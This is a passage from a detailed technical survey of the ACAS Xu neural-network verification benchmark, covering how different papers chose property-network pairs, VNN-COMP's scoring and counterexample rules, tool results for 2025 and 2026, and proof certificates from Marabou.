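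The networks also have only five inputs, which suits verifiers that cut the input region into smaller boxes. Halving the range of every input once gives 2^5 = 32 boxes. A network that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits has 784 inputs, so the same step would give 2^784 boxes. ReluVal, which halves input ranges, finished every ACAS Xu property that Wang and colleagues tested. On an MNIST network, it could prove that the answer stays the same for 956 of 1,000 images if each pixel changes by at most 1, but for only 721 if each changes by at most 2. The number fell quickly towards zero for larger changes.

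Having few inputs can also help indirectly. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference in itself on the ACAS Xu networks. A quick estimate of which split would achieve the most did help, and they could use it because they were splitting inputs.

The ACAS Xu queries also had a useful range of difficulty. Bunel and colleagues compared them with two other sets. One had 500 queries about a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, and most solvers finished all of them in about ten seconds. The other had 27 queries on digit networks of various shapes, and every solver solved fewer than half. The ACAS Xu queries fell between these sets in difficulty, so they could separate good solvers from mediocre ones.

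Some of the properties hold and others fail, so a verifier needs tight bounds to prove the first kind and a good search to find counterexamples to the second. In tests by Bunel and colleagues, Planet proved some of the ACAS Xu properties that hold but solved none of the violated ones. Wang and colleagues tested 40 violated properties with a well-known attack that starts from random inputs and follows the network's gradients towards a counterexample. The attack found counterexamples to 24 of the properties with 50 starting points, but to only 6 with 10 starting points. ReluVal found counterexamples to all 40.

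Wang and colleagues reran Reluplex alongside ReluVal and reported that ReluVal was 200 times faster on average. That figure depends heavily on how the average is calculated. In their table, the times for the original ten properties add up to about 49 hours for ReluVal and at least 314 for Reluplex, a ratio of at least 6.4. ReluVal was more than 4,700 times faster on φ6 but barely faster on φ2, which took up two thirds of ReluVal's total time.

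Their table also understates the speedup on φ8. It lists Reluplex's time as 43,200.01 seconds, which looks like a twelve-hour time limit, although Wang and colleagues don't mark it as one. Reluplex had taken 40,102 seconds on φ8 in 2017, and most of the other reruns took about a fifth longer than the originals, so it probably ran out of time shortly before it would have finished.

The set's apparent link to a real aircraft system may have added to its appeal. Wang and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as a system that uses neural networks and is due to be installed in more than 30,000 passenger and cargo aircraft. That number is very unlikely to refer to ACAS Xu, which is meant for unmanned aircraft, and the finished standard uses tables instead of networks.

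### The 188 queries of Bunel and colleagues

Bunel and colleagues turn every query into a search for a minimum. They add layers to the network so that it returns a single number, which is positive wherever the scores meet the property's condition. For φ5, which requires strong right to have the lowest score, a suitable number is

m = min(y_COC, y_WL, y_WR, y_SL) − y_SR.

If the smallest value of m in the input region is positive, φ5 holds. This replaces the four queries that Reluplex needs with one.

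To check whether m can be negative, the program splits the problem into parts and calculates a lower bound on m for each part. If the bound is positive, the part contains no counterexample and the program discards it. It splits the remaining parts again. The program also tries individual inputs, and any input with a negative m is a counterexample. This method, known as branch and bound, is common in optimization. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of it that split and bound in different ways.

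Their best version, BaBSB, solved 185 of the 188 ACAS Xu queries (98.40 percent) with a limit of one hour each. Reluplex solved 149 (79.26 percent) with a limit of two hours. BaBSB took about six times as long as Reluplex for each part it examined, but it had far fewer parts to examine because its bounds were tighter.

Bunel and colleagues checked every counterexample and found no false ones from Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, whereas Wang and colleagues did find some. The time limit may explain the difference, since Reluplex could have timed out before returning a false counterexample.

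The 2017 paper and its supplement do not explain where the number 188 comes from. They describe the queries as properties from the Reluplex release that cover various scenarios, and they plot proved and violated properties separately but do not give counts for each. The expanded journal version, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020), uses the same number and nearly the same description.

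One way to reach 188 is to leave φ7, on which Reluplex had timed out, off the original list. Properties φ1 to φ4 then give 165 pairs, which need one query each, and splitting φ5, φ6, φ8, φ9 and φ10 as Reluplex requires adds 4 + 8 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 23 queries. The match may be a coincidence, especially since Bunel and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that such properties need no splitting. Their released data should settle the matter. If the guess is right, φ6 on its single network counts eight times in their percentages, while each pair from φ1 to φ4 counts once.

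### The five properties that ReluVal added

Wang and colleagues ran the ten original properties, without φ2 on N(4,2) and N(5,3), and wrote five more:

| Property | Networks | Input region | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ11 | N(1,1) | Same as φ5 | Strong right scores lower than COC |
| φ12 | N(3,3) | Same as φ1 and φ2 | COC lowest |
| φ13 | N(1,1) | ρ from 60,000 to 60,760 ft, any θ and ψ, both speeds from 0 to 360 ft/s | COC lowest |
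| φ14 | N(4,1), N(5,1) | Same as φ5 | Strong right lowest |
| φ15 | N(4,1), N(5,1) | Same as φ5, but with θ from −0.4 to −0.2 | Strong left lowest |

φ11 adds nothing to φ5. Both concern the same region of the same network, and if strong right has the lowest score of all, it also scores lower than COC. In effect, φ11 is one of φ5's four queries run alone, and Reluplex took about a fifth as long on it as on φ5. Its description also says that the vertical separation is "comparably large", but N(1,1) is the network for τ = 0, when there is none left. The description would suit a network with a higher τ, where φ11 would have been a new requirement.

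φ12 is the strong version of φ2. It requires COC to be the best advisory for a distant, slow intruder, while φ2 only requires that it not be the worst. Wang and colleagues give no verdict for it, but their running times suggest that it fails. ReluVal finished φ12 in a tenth of a second. If that had been a proof, it would also have proved φ2 on N(3,3), which is one of the pairs that took ReluVal longest in later tests. A counterexample, on the other hand, can turn up at the first midpoint that ReluVal tries. This also fits the totals for Neurify, which suggest that one of the seven added pairs fails.

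φ13 asks for something that the original list lacks: COC for distant, slow aircraft in every direction and on every heading. φ6 and φ10 require COC only for intruders on nearly opposite courses. Even at the highest speeds φ13 allows, two aircraft flying straight at each other would need more than 80 seconds to meet. However, the region includes ownship speeds below 100 feet per second, which are outside the networks' input range.

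φ14 and φ15 add the left-right comparison that is missing from the original ten. For an intruder on the left they require a strong right, and for one on the right a strong left, whichever strong turn came before. Half of these cases are reversals, in which the network has to overcome its preference for repeating the previous advisory. The two regions are not quite mirror images, because both use headings just above −π. A true reflection would use headings just below π for one of them.

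Wang and colleagues also tested three narrow slices of the input space, called S1 to S3, to map where a network violates a requirement. S1 tests network N(4,1) with the intruder slightly to the left of the ownship and on a nearly opposite course. Only the distance varies, and the network should advise a strong right. ReluVal proved that it does so from 400 to about 6,400 feet and found violations from there to 10,000 feet. But both aircraft fly at 10 feet per second (six knots), which for the ownship is a tenth of the lowest speed in the networks' input range. Together they would need more than five minutes to cover 6,400 feet, so a network that stops advising a strong turn at that distance may well be right.

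### From selected networks to all 45

The 2019 evaluation of Marabou appears to have extended φ1 to φ4 to all 45 networks. Marabou's developers report using 180 ACAS Xu benchmarks without listing the properties, but 180 is four times 45, and they cannot simply have selected from the original list of 171 property-network pairs. The organizers of VNN-COMP later also attributed the choice of all 45 networks to Reluplex's developers, several of whom worked on Marabou.

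The face-lattice comparison of 2020 uses the same four properties on all 45 networks, and NNV's developers also ran φ3 on the three networks that the original list leaves out. Convenience may have been one reason, since using every network leaves no exceptions to track and each of the four properties needs only one query over one box. A verifier that cannot handle disjunctions in a property can therefore run all 180 pairs without extra work.

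φ1 to φ4 are a weak description of safe behavior. A network that gave weak left a score of 0, COC a score of 1 and the other advisories a score of 2 for every input would be useless, but it would satisfy all four properties. COC's score would stay below 1,500 and would never be the highest or lowest. Leaving out φ5 to φ10 removes every property that requires a particular advisory, as well as φ7, the only one that covers nearly the whole input space.

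The table compares the main sets. The last column applies the verdicts now on record, which sometimes differ from those in the papers.

| Source | φ1 | φ2 | φ3 | φ4 | φ5 to φ10 | Added properties | Total | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, 2017 | 45 | 36 | 42 | 42 | 6 | 0 | 171 | 36 |
| Bunel and colleagues, 2017 and 2020 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 188 queries | Not stated |
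| Wang and colleagues, ReluVal, 2018 | 45 | 34 | 42 | 42 | 6 | 7 | 176 | 35, plus probably φ12 |
| Marabou, 2019 (inferred from the total) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 45 |
| Face-lattice comparison, 2020 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 45 |
| VNN-COMP | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 6 | 0 | 186 | 47 |

Some papers also used smaller selections for particular measurements. Bunel and colleagues counted splits on 20 ACAS Xu properties, and the ReluVal paper used a selection of 40 violated properties. Neither paper lists the properties it selected.

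### How the differences affect comparisons

Reluplex's success rate depended on the test conditions. In 2017 it returned an answer for 166 of 171 pairs, or 97 percent. In the tests by Bunel and colleagues, its rate was 79 percent. The program had not become worse, but each query now had a two-hour limit, which was less than the average time Reluplex had needed for φ1 in 2017. The different sets may also explain some of the gap, but it is impossible to say how much without the list of 188 queries.

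A few difficult pairs can also dominate the total time. In the face-lattice comparison, three networks took up nearly all of ReluVal's time for φ2. Wang and colleagues had left out two of these in 2018 because Reluplex gave false counterexamples, and the omission also removed some of the hardest cases from both programs' totals. A total for φ2 from the ReluVal paper is therefore not comparable with one that covers all 36 or 45 networks.

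The choice of pairs also affects what a good result shows about a verifier's ability to find counterexamples. Most violations in the set of 180 are of φ2, so a verifier could do well by finding the points where COC scores worst and still be slow to find the strong turns that violate φ7.

Even on identical pairs, the rankings depend on hardware and supporting software. With four processor cores and a one-hour limit, Marabou was generally slower than ReluVal, but with 64 cores it was faster on average. Bunel and colleagues caution that Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, a free linear solver, while the other methods in their comparison used the commercial solver Gurobi, which may be faster. Marabou's developers had found that passing problems to GLPK and reading back the results slowed Reluplex down, so they wrote their own solver. Part of any speedup over Reluplex may therefore come from the linear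 solver rather than a better way of handling ReLUs.

### Slips in copying

Several authors restated the properties in their own tables, where some numbers differ from the originals. For φ9, Wang and colleagues give θ the range from φ10, which moves the intruder from slightly right of the ownship's nose to well to the left of the ownship or behind it.

The running times suggest that the mistake is only in the paper's text, not in the code. With the printed range, φ9 would require a strong left even when the intruder is on the left. A network is unlikely to advise that throughout the region, so ReluVal should have found a counterexample quickly. Instead it ran for more than four hours, which is typical of a difficult proof. The rerun of Reluplex by Wang and colleagues also supports this explanation. It took 17 percent longer on φ9 than in 2017, close to the 19 to 22 percent increases for φ5,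 φ6 and φ10. With a different region, the increase for φ9 would probably have differed more from the others. Confirming this would require the code that they ran.

MathWorks prints the wrong intruder speed for φ4, 0 to 400 feet per second. That is the correct range for φ5, the next row in the table, so someone probably copied it from there. The program takes its bounds from a separate file that the guide does not display. The program's correct verdicts don't show which range it used, because with either range the ownship is rapidly catching up with an intruder close ahead, and the networks may well give the same kind of advice.

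MathWorks also misdescribes the names of the network files, giving the first number as the index for τ and the second as the index for the previous advisory. Its own example uses the correct order, with 3_2 standing for weak right and one second. Anyone who followed the description would look for φ7's network under 9_1 and find no such file, but for φ10 they would load N(5,4) instead of N(4,5) and get no warning.

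Descriptions of the angles have changed too. Wang and colleagues define θ as the ownship's heading relative to the intruder and ψ as the intruder's heading relative to the ownship. Each angle would then be the negative of the other, so the encounters in φ3, with θ near 0 and ψ near π, could not exist. VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a guide for users of NNV, describes ψ as the direction to the ownship relative to the intruder's heading. Under that definition, a ψ near π would put the ownship behind the intruder, so φ3 would concern an intruder flying away. Neither description affects a verifier, which uses only the numerical values, but both could mislead someone judging whether a counterexample is dangerous.

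## The set in VNN-COMP, 2020 to 2026

Results from different papers were hard to compare because each paper used its own version of the set. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, avoids this by giving every team the same 186 property-network pairs, in the same files and with the same time limit.

### From an informal comparison to a fixed benchmark

The ACAS Xu networks have been part of the competition since it began in 2020. The first edition was an informal comparison in which each team ran its own tool on its own computers, so a difference in speed could come from the hardware. In 2021 the organizers ran the tools themselves on rented Amazon servers and required ONNX, a common file format, for the networks and VNN-LIB for the properties. Developers no longer had to write a converter to use the networks, as Bunel and colleagues had done in 2017.

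The 2022 edition added a standard format for counterexamples and automated the whole evaluation. It appears to have run the ACAS Xu set without counting it towards the ranking. The set counted again in 2023, and the later editions still use the name "acasxu_2023" for it.

Since 2024 the competition has had two scored tracks. According to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), a proposed benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets fewer votes. ACAS Xu was almost certainly in the regular track in 2024, since at least five of the eight teams ran their tools on it. It was in the regular track in 2025 and in 2026, when that track had 24 benchmarks.

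Most of the other benchmarks use much larger networks. In 2026 they included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The ACAS Xu networks have stayed in the competition despite being so small, probably because nearly every verifier can read them. All 13 tools in the 2026 edition returned results on them, but only four did on the image classifier.

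### 186 instances in six hours

In VNN-COMP, an instance is one property, one network and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The 186 ACAS Xu instances cover φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and φ5 to φ10 on one network each.

The competition limits each benchmark to six hours, counted as the sum of its time limits. Each ACAS Xu instance gets 116 seconds, so a tool that timed out on every instance would take

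186 × 116 s = 21,576 s,

which is 24 seconds less than six hours. With 117 seconds per instance the total would be 21,762 seconds, so 116 is the largest whole number that fits. The limit therefore comes from the competition's budget and does not reflect how hard the properties are. It is short by the standards of 2017, when Reluplex needed 2.7 hours on average for each proof of φ1.

But the hardware is far more powerful. Each team chooses one of three similarly priced types of server, which have either 64 virtual processors or a graphics card and fewer processors. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used a graphics card. A single ACAS Xu network is too small to need one, but a verifier that splits the input region into thousands of pieces can use it to process many of them at once.

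Some tools take several seconds to start. The organizers measure this overhead on trivial networks and adjust the time limits for it. In 2026 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT, almost a tenth of the limit.

### A VNN-LIB file line by line

The benchmark has only ten VNN-LIB files, one for each property. A file does not name a network, so the same file for φ3 serves all 45 networks. The first version of VNN-LIB is a small part of SMT-LIB, an older language for logic solvers. In that language, φ3 looks like this, with numbers rounded to six decimals:

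```
; Property 3
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)
(declare-const X_3 Real)
(declare-const X_4 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_4 Real)

; distance: 1500 to 1800 ft
(assert (>= X_0 -0.303531))
(assert (<= X_0 -0.298553))
; direction of the intruder: -0.06 to 0.06 rad
(assert (>= X_1 -0.009549))
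(assert (<= X_1 0.009549))
; heading of the intruder: 3.10 rad to pi
(assert (>= X_2 0.493380))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
; speed of the ownship: 980 to 1200 ft/s
(assert (>= X_3 0.3))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
; speed of the intruder: 960 to 1200 ft/s
(assert (>= X_4 0.3))
(assert (<= X_4 0.5))

; COC has the lowest score
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
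```

A semicolon starts a comment, which the verifier ignores. The ten `declare-const` lines declare the variables as real numbers. X_0 to X_4 are the network's inputs, in the order ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int. Y_0 to Y_4 are the scores of COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

Each `assert` line adds a condition, and all must be true at once. The operator comes first, so `(<= X_0 -0.298553)` means X_0 ≤ −0.298553. The first ten conditions set a lower and an upper limit for each input in normalized units, so the limit of −0.298553 on X_0 stands for 1,800 feet.

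Because the file describes a counterexample, its last four conditions negate φ3 by requiring COC to have the lowest score. "Sat" therefore means the network violates φ3, and "unsat" means φ3 holds.

For example, an intruder might be 1,650 feet straight ahead, flying directly towards the ownship at 1,080 feet per second while the ownship flies at 1,090. The normalized inputs are −0.301042, 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, all within the limits. If a network gave the scores 0.10, −0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04, the first output condition would require 0.10 ≤ −0.02, which is false, so this input would not be a counterexample. If the score of COC were −0.05 instead of 0.10, all four conditions would be true and the verifier could return this input with the answer "sat".

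The file for φ2 differs only in the numbers in its input conditions and in its four final comparisons, which use `>=` instead of `<=`. φ5 can fail in four ways, so its file joins the four cases with `or`. VNN-LIB also allows `or` in the input conditions, so one file can hold the two separate boxes of φ6. The eight queries that Reluplex would need for φ6 therefore count as one instance in the competition.

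The first version of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar and no standard program for reading it. Every team wrote its own reader, and Ladner and colleagues report that these readers accepted slightly different files. The format also could not express a property that involves several networks, or one network run on several inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict rules for variable types, and ready-made readers for several programming languages. It also allows nonlinear operations and more than one network.

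The ten ACAS Xu properties need none of these additions, since each concerns one network, one input and linear conditions. In 2026 the organizers supplied the properties in both versions of the format, so a tool could use the old version if it did not support something in the new one. The organizers plan to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027. The main benefit for ACAS Xu will be that all tools interpret the files the same way.

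### How the competition scores an answer

A correct "holds" and a correct "violated" each earn 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" earns nothing. The penalty has been this high since 2023.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75 percent likely to be right. A tool that answered "holds" on every ACAS Xu instance would be right 139 times and wrong 47 times, and would score −5,660 points.

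Benchmarks have very different numbers of instances, so the organizers convert the points into a score out of 100. They divide a tool's points by those of the best tool on that benchmark:

benchmark score = 100 × points / points of the best tool.

The best possible result on ACAS Xu is 1,860 points. In 2026 nnenum answered 183 instances correctly and one wrongly, which gave it 1,830 − 150 = 1,680 points and a score of 90.3. If it had timed out on that instance instead, it would have scored 98.4. A negative total counts as zero.

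VNN-COMP then adds up the scores from all benchmarks in a track, so every benchmark has the same weight. One ACAS Xu instance is worth 0.54 points in the overall ranking. An instance of the large image classifier benchmark is worth 5.6 points because that benchmark has only 18 instances.

Under the 2021 rules, a violation that random testing or a simple attack could find earned 1 point instead of 10, since finding it did not require a verifier. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 edition, looks for counterexamples only with a standard attack that follows the network's gradients. It found 38 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations. If those 38 earned 1 point each, as under the 2021 rules, the maximum score would fall from 1,860 to 1,518 points, and the share of it from violations would fall from 25 to 8 percent.

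Early editions also gave the fastest tools a bonus. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions did not, so a tool that takes a tenth of a second gets the same points as one that takes 115 seconds.

### Settling disagreements without an answer key

The organizers have no official list of answers for ACAS Xu. If one tool answers "holds" and another "violated", the second has to supply a counterexample. The organizers run the network on that input themselves, using the standard program ONNX Runtime, and ignore any scores the tool reported. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered "holds" gets the penalty; otherwise, the tool that submitted it does.

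This procedure is simple and mostly fair, but it penalizes a wrong "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. If all the tools miss a violation, each earns 10 points for the same mistake. Some other benchmarks are built to expose such errors. SAT ReLU, for instance, turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, so the correct verdicts are known in advance.

The rules also don't require a proof. SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das, tests a network at many well-spread inputs, searches around the most extreme scores, and answers "unsat" if it finds no input that breaks the property. Das describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because the true extremes may lie elsewhere. In 2026 SobolBox correctly answered "unsat" on 115 ACAS Xu instances and received as many points for each as a tool with a complete proof. These results are therefore listed as "verified", although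 SobolBox didn't prove that the properties hold. The organizers' long-term goal is to require a proof that another program can check.

### Counterexamples close to the limit

Rounding can affect this check too. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another.

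The organizers therefore calculated the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a condition by up to one millionth. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, the tolerance moved the tool NNV from first place to last, because 19 of its "holds" answers then counted as wrong. On ACAS Xu, the tolerance did not change any of the seven tools' results.

If a tolerance allows a counterexample to lie slightly outside the input region, the competition is in effect checking a larger region than the one in the file. A property can hold in the original region but fail in the larger one, so one tool could correctly prove the property while another earned points for refuting it.

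φ4, which fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly 0, shows how this could happen. An input tolerance of 0.0001 in normalized units, for example, would add encounters in which the heading differs by up to 0.036 degrees and the distance is up to 6 feet outside its range.

For 2026 the organizers removed the tolerance on inputs and kept a small one on scores. They also fixed the exact versions of the software that recomputes the scores. A submitted counterexample now has one of three outcomes:

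| Input | Recomputed scores | Points | Effect on tools that answered "holds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Meet the conditions exactly | 10 | Their answer counts as wrong |
| Inside the region | Miss the conditions by at most 0.0001 | 10 | None |
| Outside the region, or scores further off | – | −150 | None |

Suppose a tool submits an input for φ3 at which COC scores 0.20005 and the lowest turn scores 0.20000. COC does not have the lowest score, so this is not a counterexample. But the gap is only 0.00005, which could be a rounding difference, so the tool gets its 10 points. A rival that proved φ3 on the same network also keeps its points. Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but the near miss no longer shows which is right.

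The margin is so small that two advisories whose scores differ by only this much are practically tied. In the units of the original score table, 0.0001 corresponds to about 0.04 points, while the table's penalty for ending an alert too early is at least 15.

The strict rule for inputs requires some care from developers. Counterexamples often lie at the edge of a region, and many of the limits in the files cannot be represented exactly in binary. Rounding could push such an input just outside the region and turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A tool can prevent this by moving the input slightly inwards and checking that it still violates the property.

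None of this has affected the ACAS Xu verdicts so far. The totals were the same under both 2025 rules and the new 2026 rule. Ladner and colleagues caution that the problem remains in general, because the scores the organizers compute are also rounded. Another version of the software could still give a different answer for an input very close to the limit.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

In both years the best tools solved every instance:

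| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools with results on ACAS Xu | 7 | 13 |
| Most instances solved by one tool | 186 | 186 |
| Tools that solved all 186 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalties for wrong answers | 1 | 50 |

The next table gives each tool's results as proofs plus violations found. "Proofs" includes all correct "holds" answers, even those that SobolBox based on sampling.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
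| α,β-CROWN | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 |
| PyRAT | 139 + 46 | 139 + 47 |
| Vibecheck | – | 139 + 47 |
| CORA | 137 + 46 | 137 + 47 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 + 47 | 139 + 44 |
| nnenum | 139 + 47 | 139 + 44, 1 wrong |
| Bright | – | 133 + 46 |
| ACT | – | 132 + 46, 3 wrong |
| NNV | 71 + 39 | 130 + 47 |
| SobolBox | 118 + 43, 1 wrong | 115 + 42 |
| n2v | – | 80 + 38 |
| SuperSimple | – | 54 + 38 |
| Agate | – | 85 + 0, 46 wrong |

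Agate accounts for 46 of the 50 penalties, all on violated pairs, so the increase from one penalty does not mean that verifiers became less reliable. Agate may have wrongly classified the properties as holding, or it may have detected many of the violations but produced invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug that its developer, David Shriver, reported. The published results count both mistakes as penalties without distinguishing them, so it is also unclear which mistake led to nnenum's one penalty, for φ2 on N(1,5).

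ACT's three penalties were for φ5, φ9 and φ10, whose files all need an `or`. It made no mistakes on φ1 to φ4, which don't need one. This suggests that ACT misread the files or mishandled the separate cases, although its developers give no explanation.

### Does the set still separate the tools?

The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer separates the best tools. The top three in the 2026 overall ranking, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, all scored 100 on it, so it did not affect their order. In 2025 α,β-CROWN beat NeuralSAT by 137 points overall, and none of the difference came from ACAS Xu. The competition no longer has a speed bonus, which might still have separated them.

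The leading tools also finish well within the time limit. Even φ2 on N(3,3), which three verifiers failed to decide in 2020, took α,β-CROWN and PyRAT 13 seconds each and Vibecheck 18 seconds in 2026. A shorter time limit would make the benchmark harder, but it would mostly test speed.

A perfect score on ACAS Xu has become easier to achieve. Vibecheck, which first entered the competition in 2026, matched α,β-CROWN's perfect score on the set and came second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI system that writes software.

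Tools below the top still differ clearly on this set, and the instances they miss show where each is weak. NeuralSAT proved all 139 properties that hold but missed the violations of φ2 on N(1,5) and N(5,3) and the violation of φ7. Bright missed only the φ7 violation. CORA found every violation but could not prove φ2 on N(3,3) or φ6. A total of 183 or 184 can therefore result from either a weak search for counterexamples or bounds too loose for the hardest proofs.

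NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs, and it calculates the set of possible scores only if no sample violates the property. In 2026 it found all 47 violations, almost all in seven to eight seconds each, which suggests that the samples were enough to find them. One was the violation on N(5,3) that had taken ReluVal almost four hours in 2020. Its proofs rose from 71 to 130 within a year, but nine were still missing.

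Konstantin Kaulen wrote the tool SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It makes one attempt to find a counterexample and one to prove the property with linear bounds, and it never splits a problem into cases. A benchmark that it solves almost completely is a poor test of more advanced tools. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances in a malware benchmark, but only 92 of 186 in ACAS Xu.

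All 54 of its proofs concern φ3 and φ4, which have tiny input regions, and it proved φ1 on none of the 45 networks. Most of the set's difficulty thus comes from the larger regions, where a verifier has to split the problem. The set remains a good test of whether a new tool can split problems efficiently.

### A test that everyone knows in advance

The ACAS Xu set stays the same each year, while many other benchmarks in the competition draw new instances. For example, the Collins benchmark, on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, had 39 proofs and 23 violations in 2025, and 45 proofs and 17 violations in 2026.

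The advantage is that results from different years are directly comparable. NNV's improvement from 110 to 177 solved instances can't come from an easier selection of instances, although other changes, such as new settings, may have contributed. Both reports list benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year as an idea for future editions, and ACAS Xu already serves that purpose to some extent.

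The disadvantage is that developers can adjust their tools to these exact instances. A program that stored the 186 verdicts and 47 counterexamples would get a perfect score without verifying anything. There is no sign that any team has done this, and the leading tools also do well on benchmarks with new instances. But a perfect score on ACAS Xu alone is weak evidence that a tool will do equally well on an unfamiliar network of the same size.

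One response has been to derive harder problems from the old ones. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes an existing network and property and produces a different network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It targets the units that need no split because their sums never change sign within the input region. For a sum z and any constant c,

z = ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c.

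If z always lies between 1 and 3, the original unit is always active. With c = 2, the right-hand side gives the same value but contains two ReLUs, each active in one half of the range and inactive in the other, so a verifier has to consider cases that did not exist before. This identity shows the principle, though ReluSplitter's construction may differ in detail.

The 2026 ReluSplitter benchmark took its starting problems from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 ReluSplitter instances. PyRAT, which solved all of the original ACAS Xu instances, solved 94. Some of the starting problems involve image classifiers, so PyRAT's lower result can't be attributed to the altered ACAS Xu networks alone.

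The 2026 edition also introduced two benchmarks based on ACAS Xu, both in the extended track and available only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report results for them but do not describe them. Judging by the names, "isomorphic_acasxu" compares networks that should behave alike, and "monotonic_acasxu" tests whether a score moves in only one direction as an input increases. Both kinds of property relate two network runs, which the first version of VNN-LIB could not express directly.

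Each has 50 instances, but only one of them separated the strongest tools:

| Tool | Isomorphic: solved of 50 | Monotonic: solved of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 38 | 50 |
| CORA | 32 | 47 |
| NNV | – | 50 |

All 50 monotonic instances are violated, and four of the five tools found every counterexample. In the isomorphic benchmark, 46 instances hold and four are violated. PyRAT proved 40 of the 46 but found none of the four violations, while Vibecheck proved 34 and found all four violations. The same three tools had tied on the original 186 instances.

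## Using the properties to test more than a yes-or-no verdict, 2021 to 2026

The leading verifiers now solve all 186 instances, so a new tool that only reproduces the verdicts adds little. Researchers have also used the same networks and properties to study whether a second program can check a proof, how often a property fails, and which search technique suits which kind of network.

### What a checkable proof contains

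A "holds" answer normally comes with no evidence that others can check. Outward rounding protects it against rounding errors but not programming mistakes. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) say that proving a mature verifier's code correct would be close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check.

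*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. A certificate is a tree. Each branching point splits one ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf is a combination of cases that Marabou has ruled out. Only linear equations and bounds remain at a leaf, and the certificate lists a multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results. If the bounds keep the left side of the sum below zero, it can't equal zero as the equation requires, so no input fits that leaf. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints contradict each other.

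The small network from the explanation of Reluplex makes a good example. Its equations, with everything moved to the left side, are

x − b₁ = 0

−x − b₂ = 0

f₁ + f₂ − y = 0.

The input x lies between −1 and 1, so f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the query asks for an output y of at least 1.5. The certificate for UNSAT has four parts:

| Part | Multipliers | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|
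| Split on the first unit | – | The active and inactive cases cover every possibility |
| Leaf for the inactive case (f₁ = 0) | 0, 0, 1 | f₁ + f₂ − y is at most 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Lemma for the active case (b₁ ≥ 0) | 1, 1, 0 | −b₁ − b₂ = 0, so b₂ is at most 0 and f₂ must be 0 |
| Leaf for the active case | 0, 0, 1 | f₁ + f₂ − y is at most 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The lemma is necessary because the last step, from b₂ ≤ 0 to f₂ = 0, follows from the ReLU and not from any linear equation. The checker therefore also has a short list of permitted ReLU rules.

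Each leaf is easy to check, but a tree can have a huge number of leaves. Isac and colleagues point out that a way to produce a short certificate for every UNSAT query would prove that NP = coNP and so settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

The researchers tested four properties, almost certainly φ1 to φ4, on all 45 networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries, and the certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves from 16 queries. The researchers passed these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that avoids rounding errors. It confirmed each one as UNSAT in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions were right despite the faulty proofs. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7 percent to the running time.

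Marabou's certificates still have two gaps. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the certificate doesn't cover the simplification. The certificate also applies to the network as an exact mathematical function, but an aircraft's computer would round the numbers when running it.

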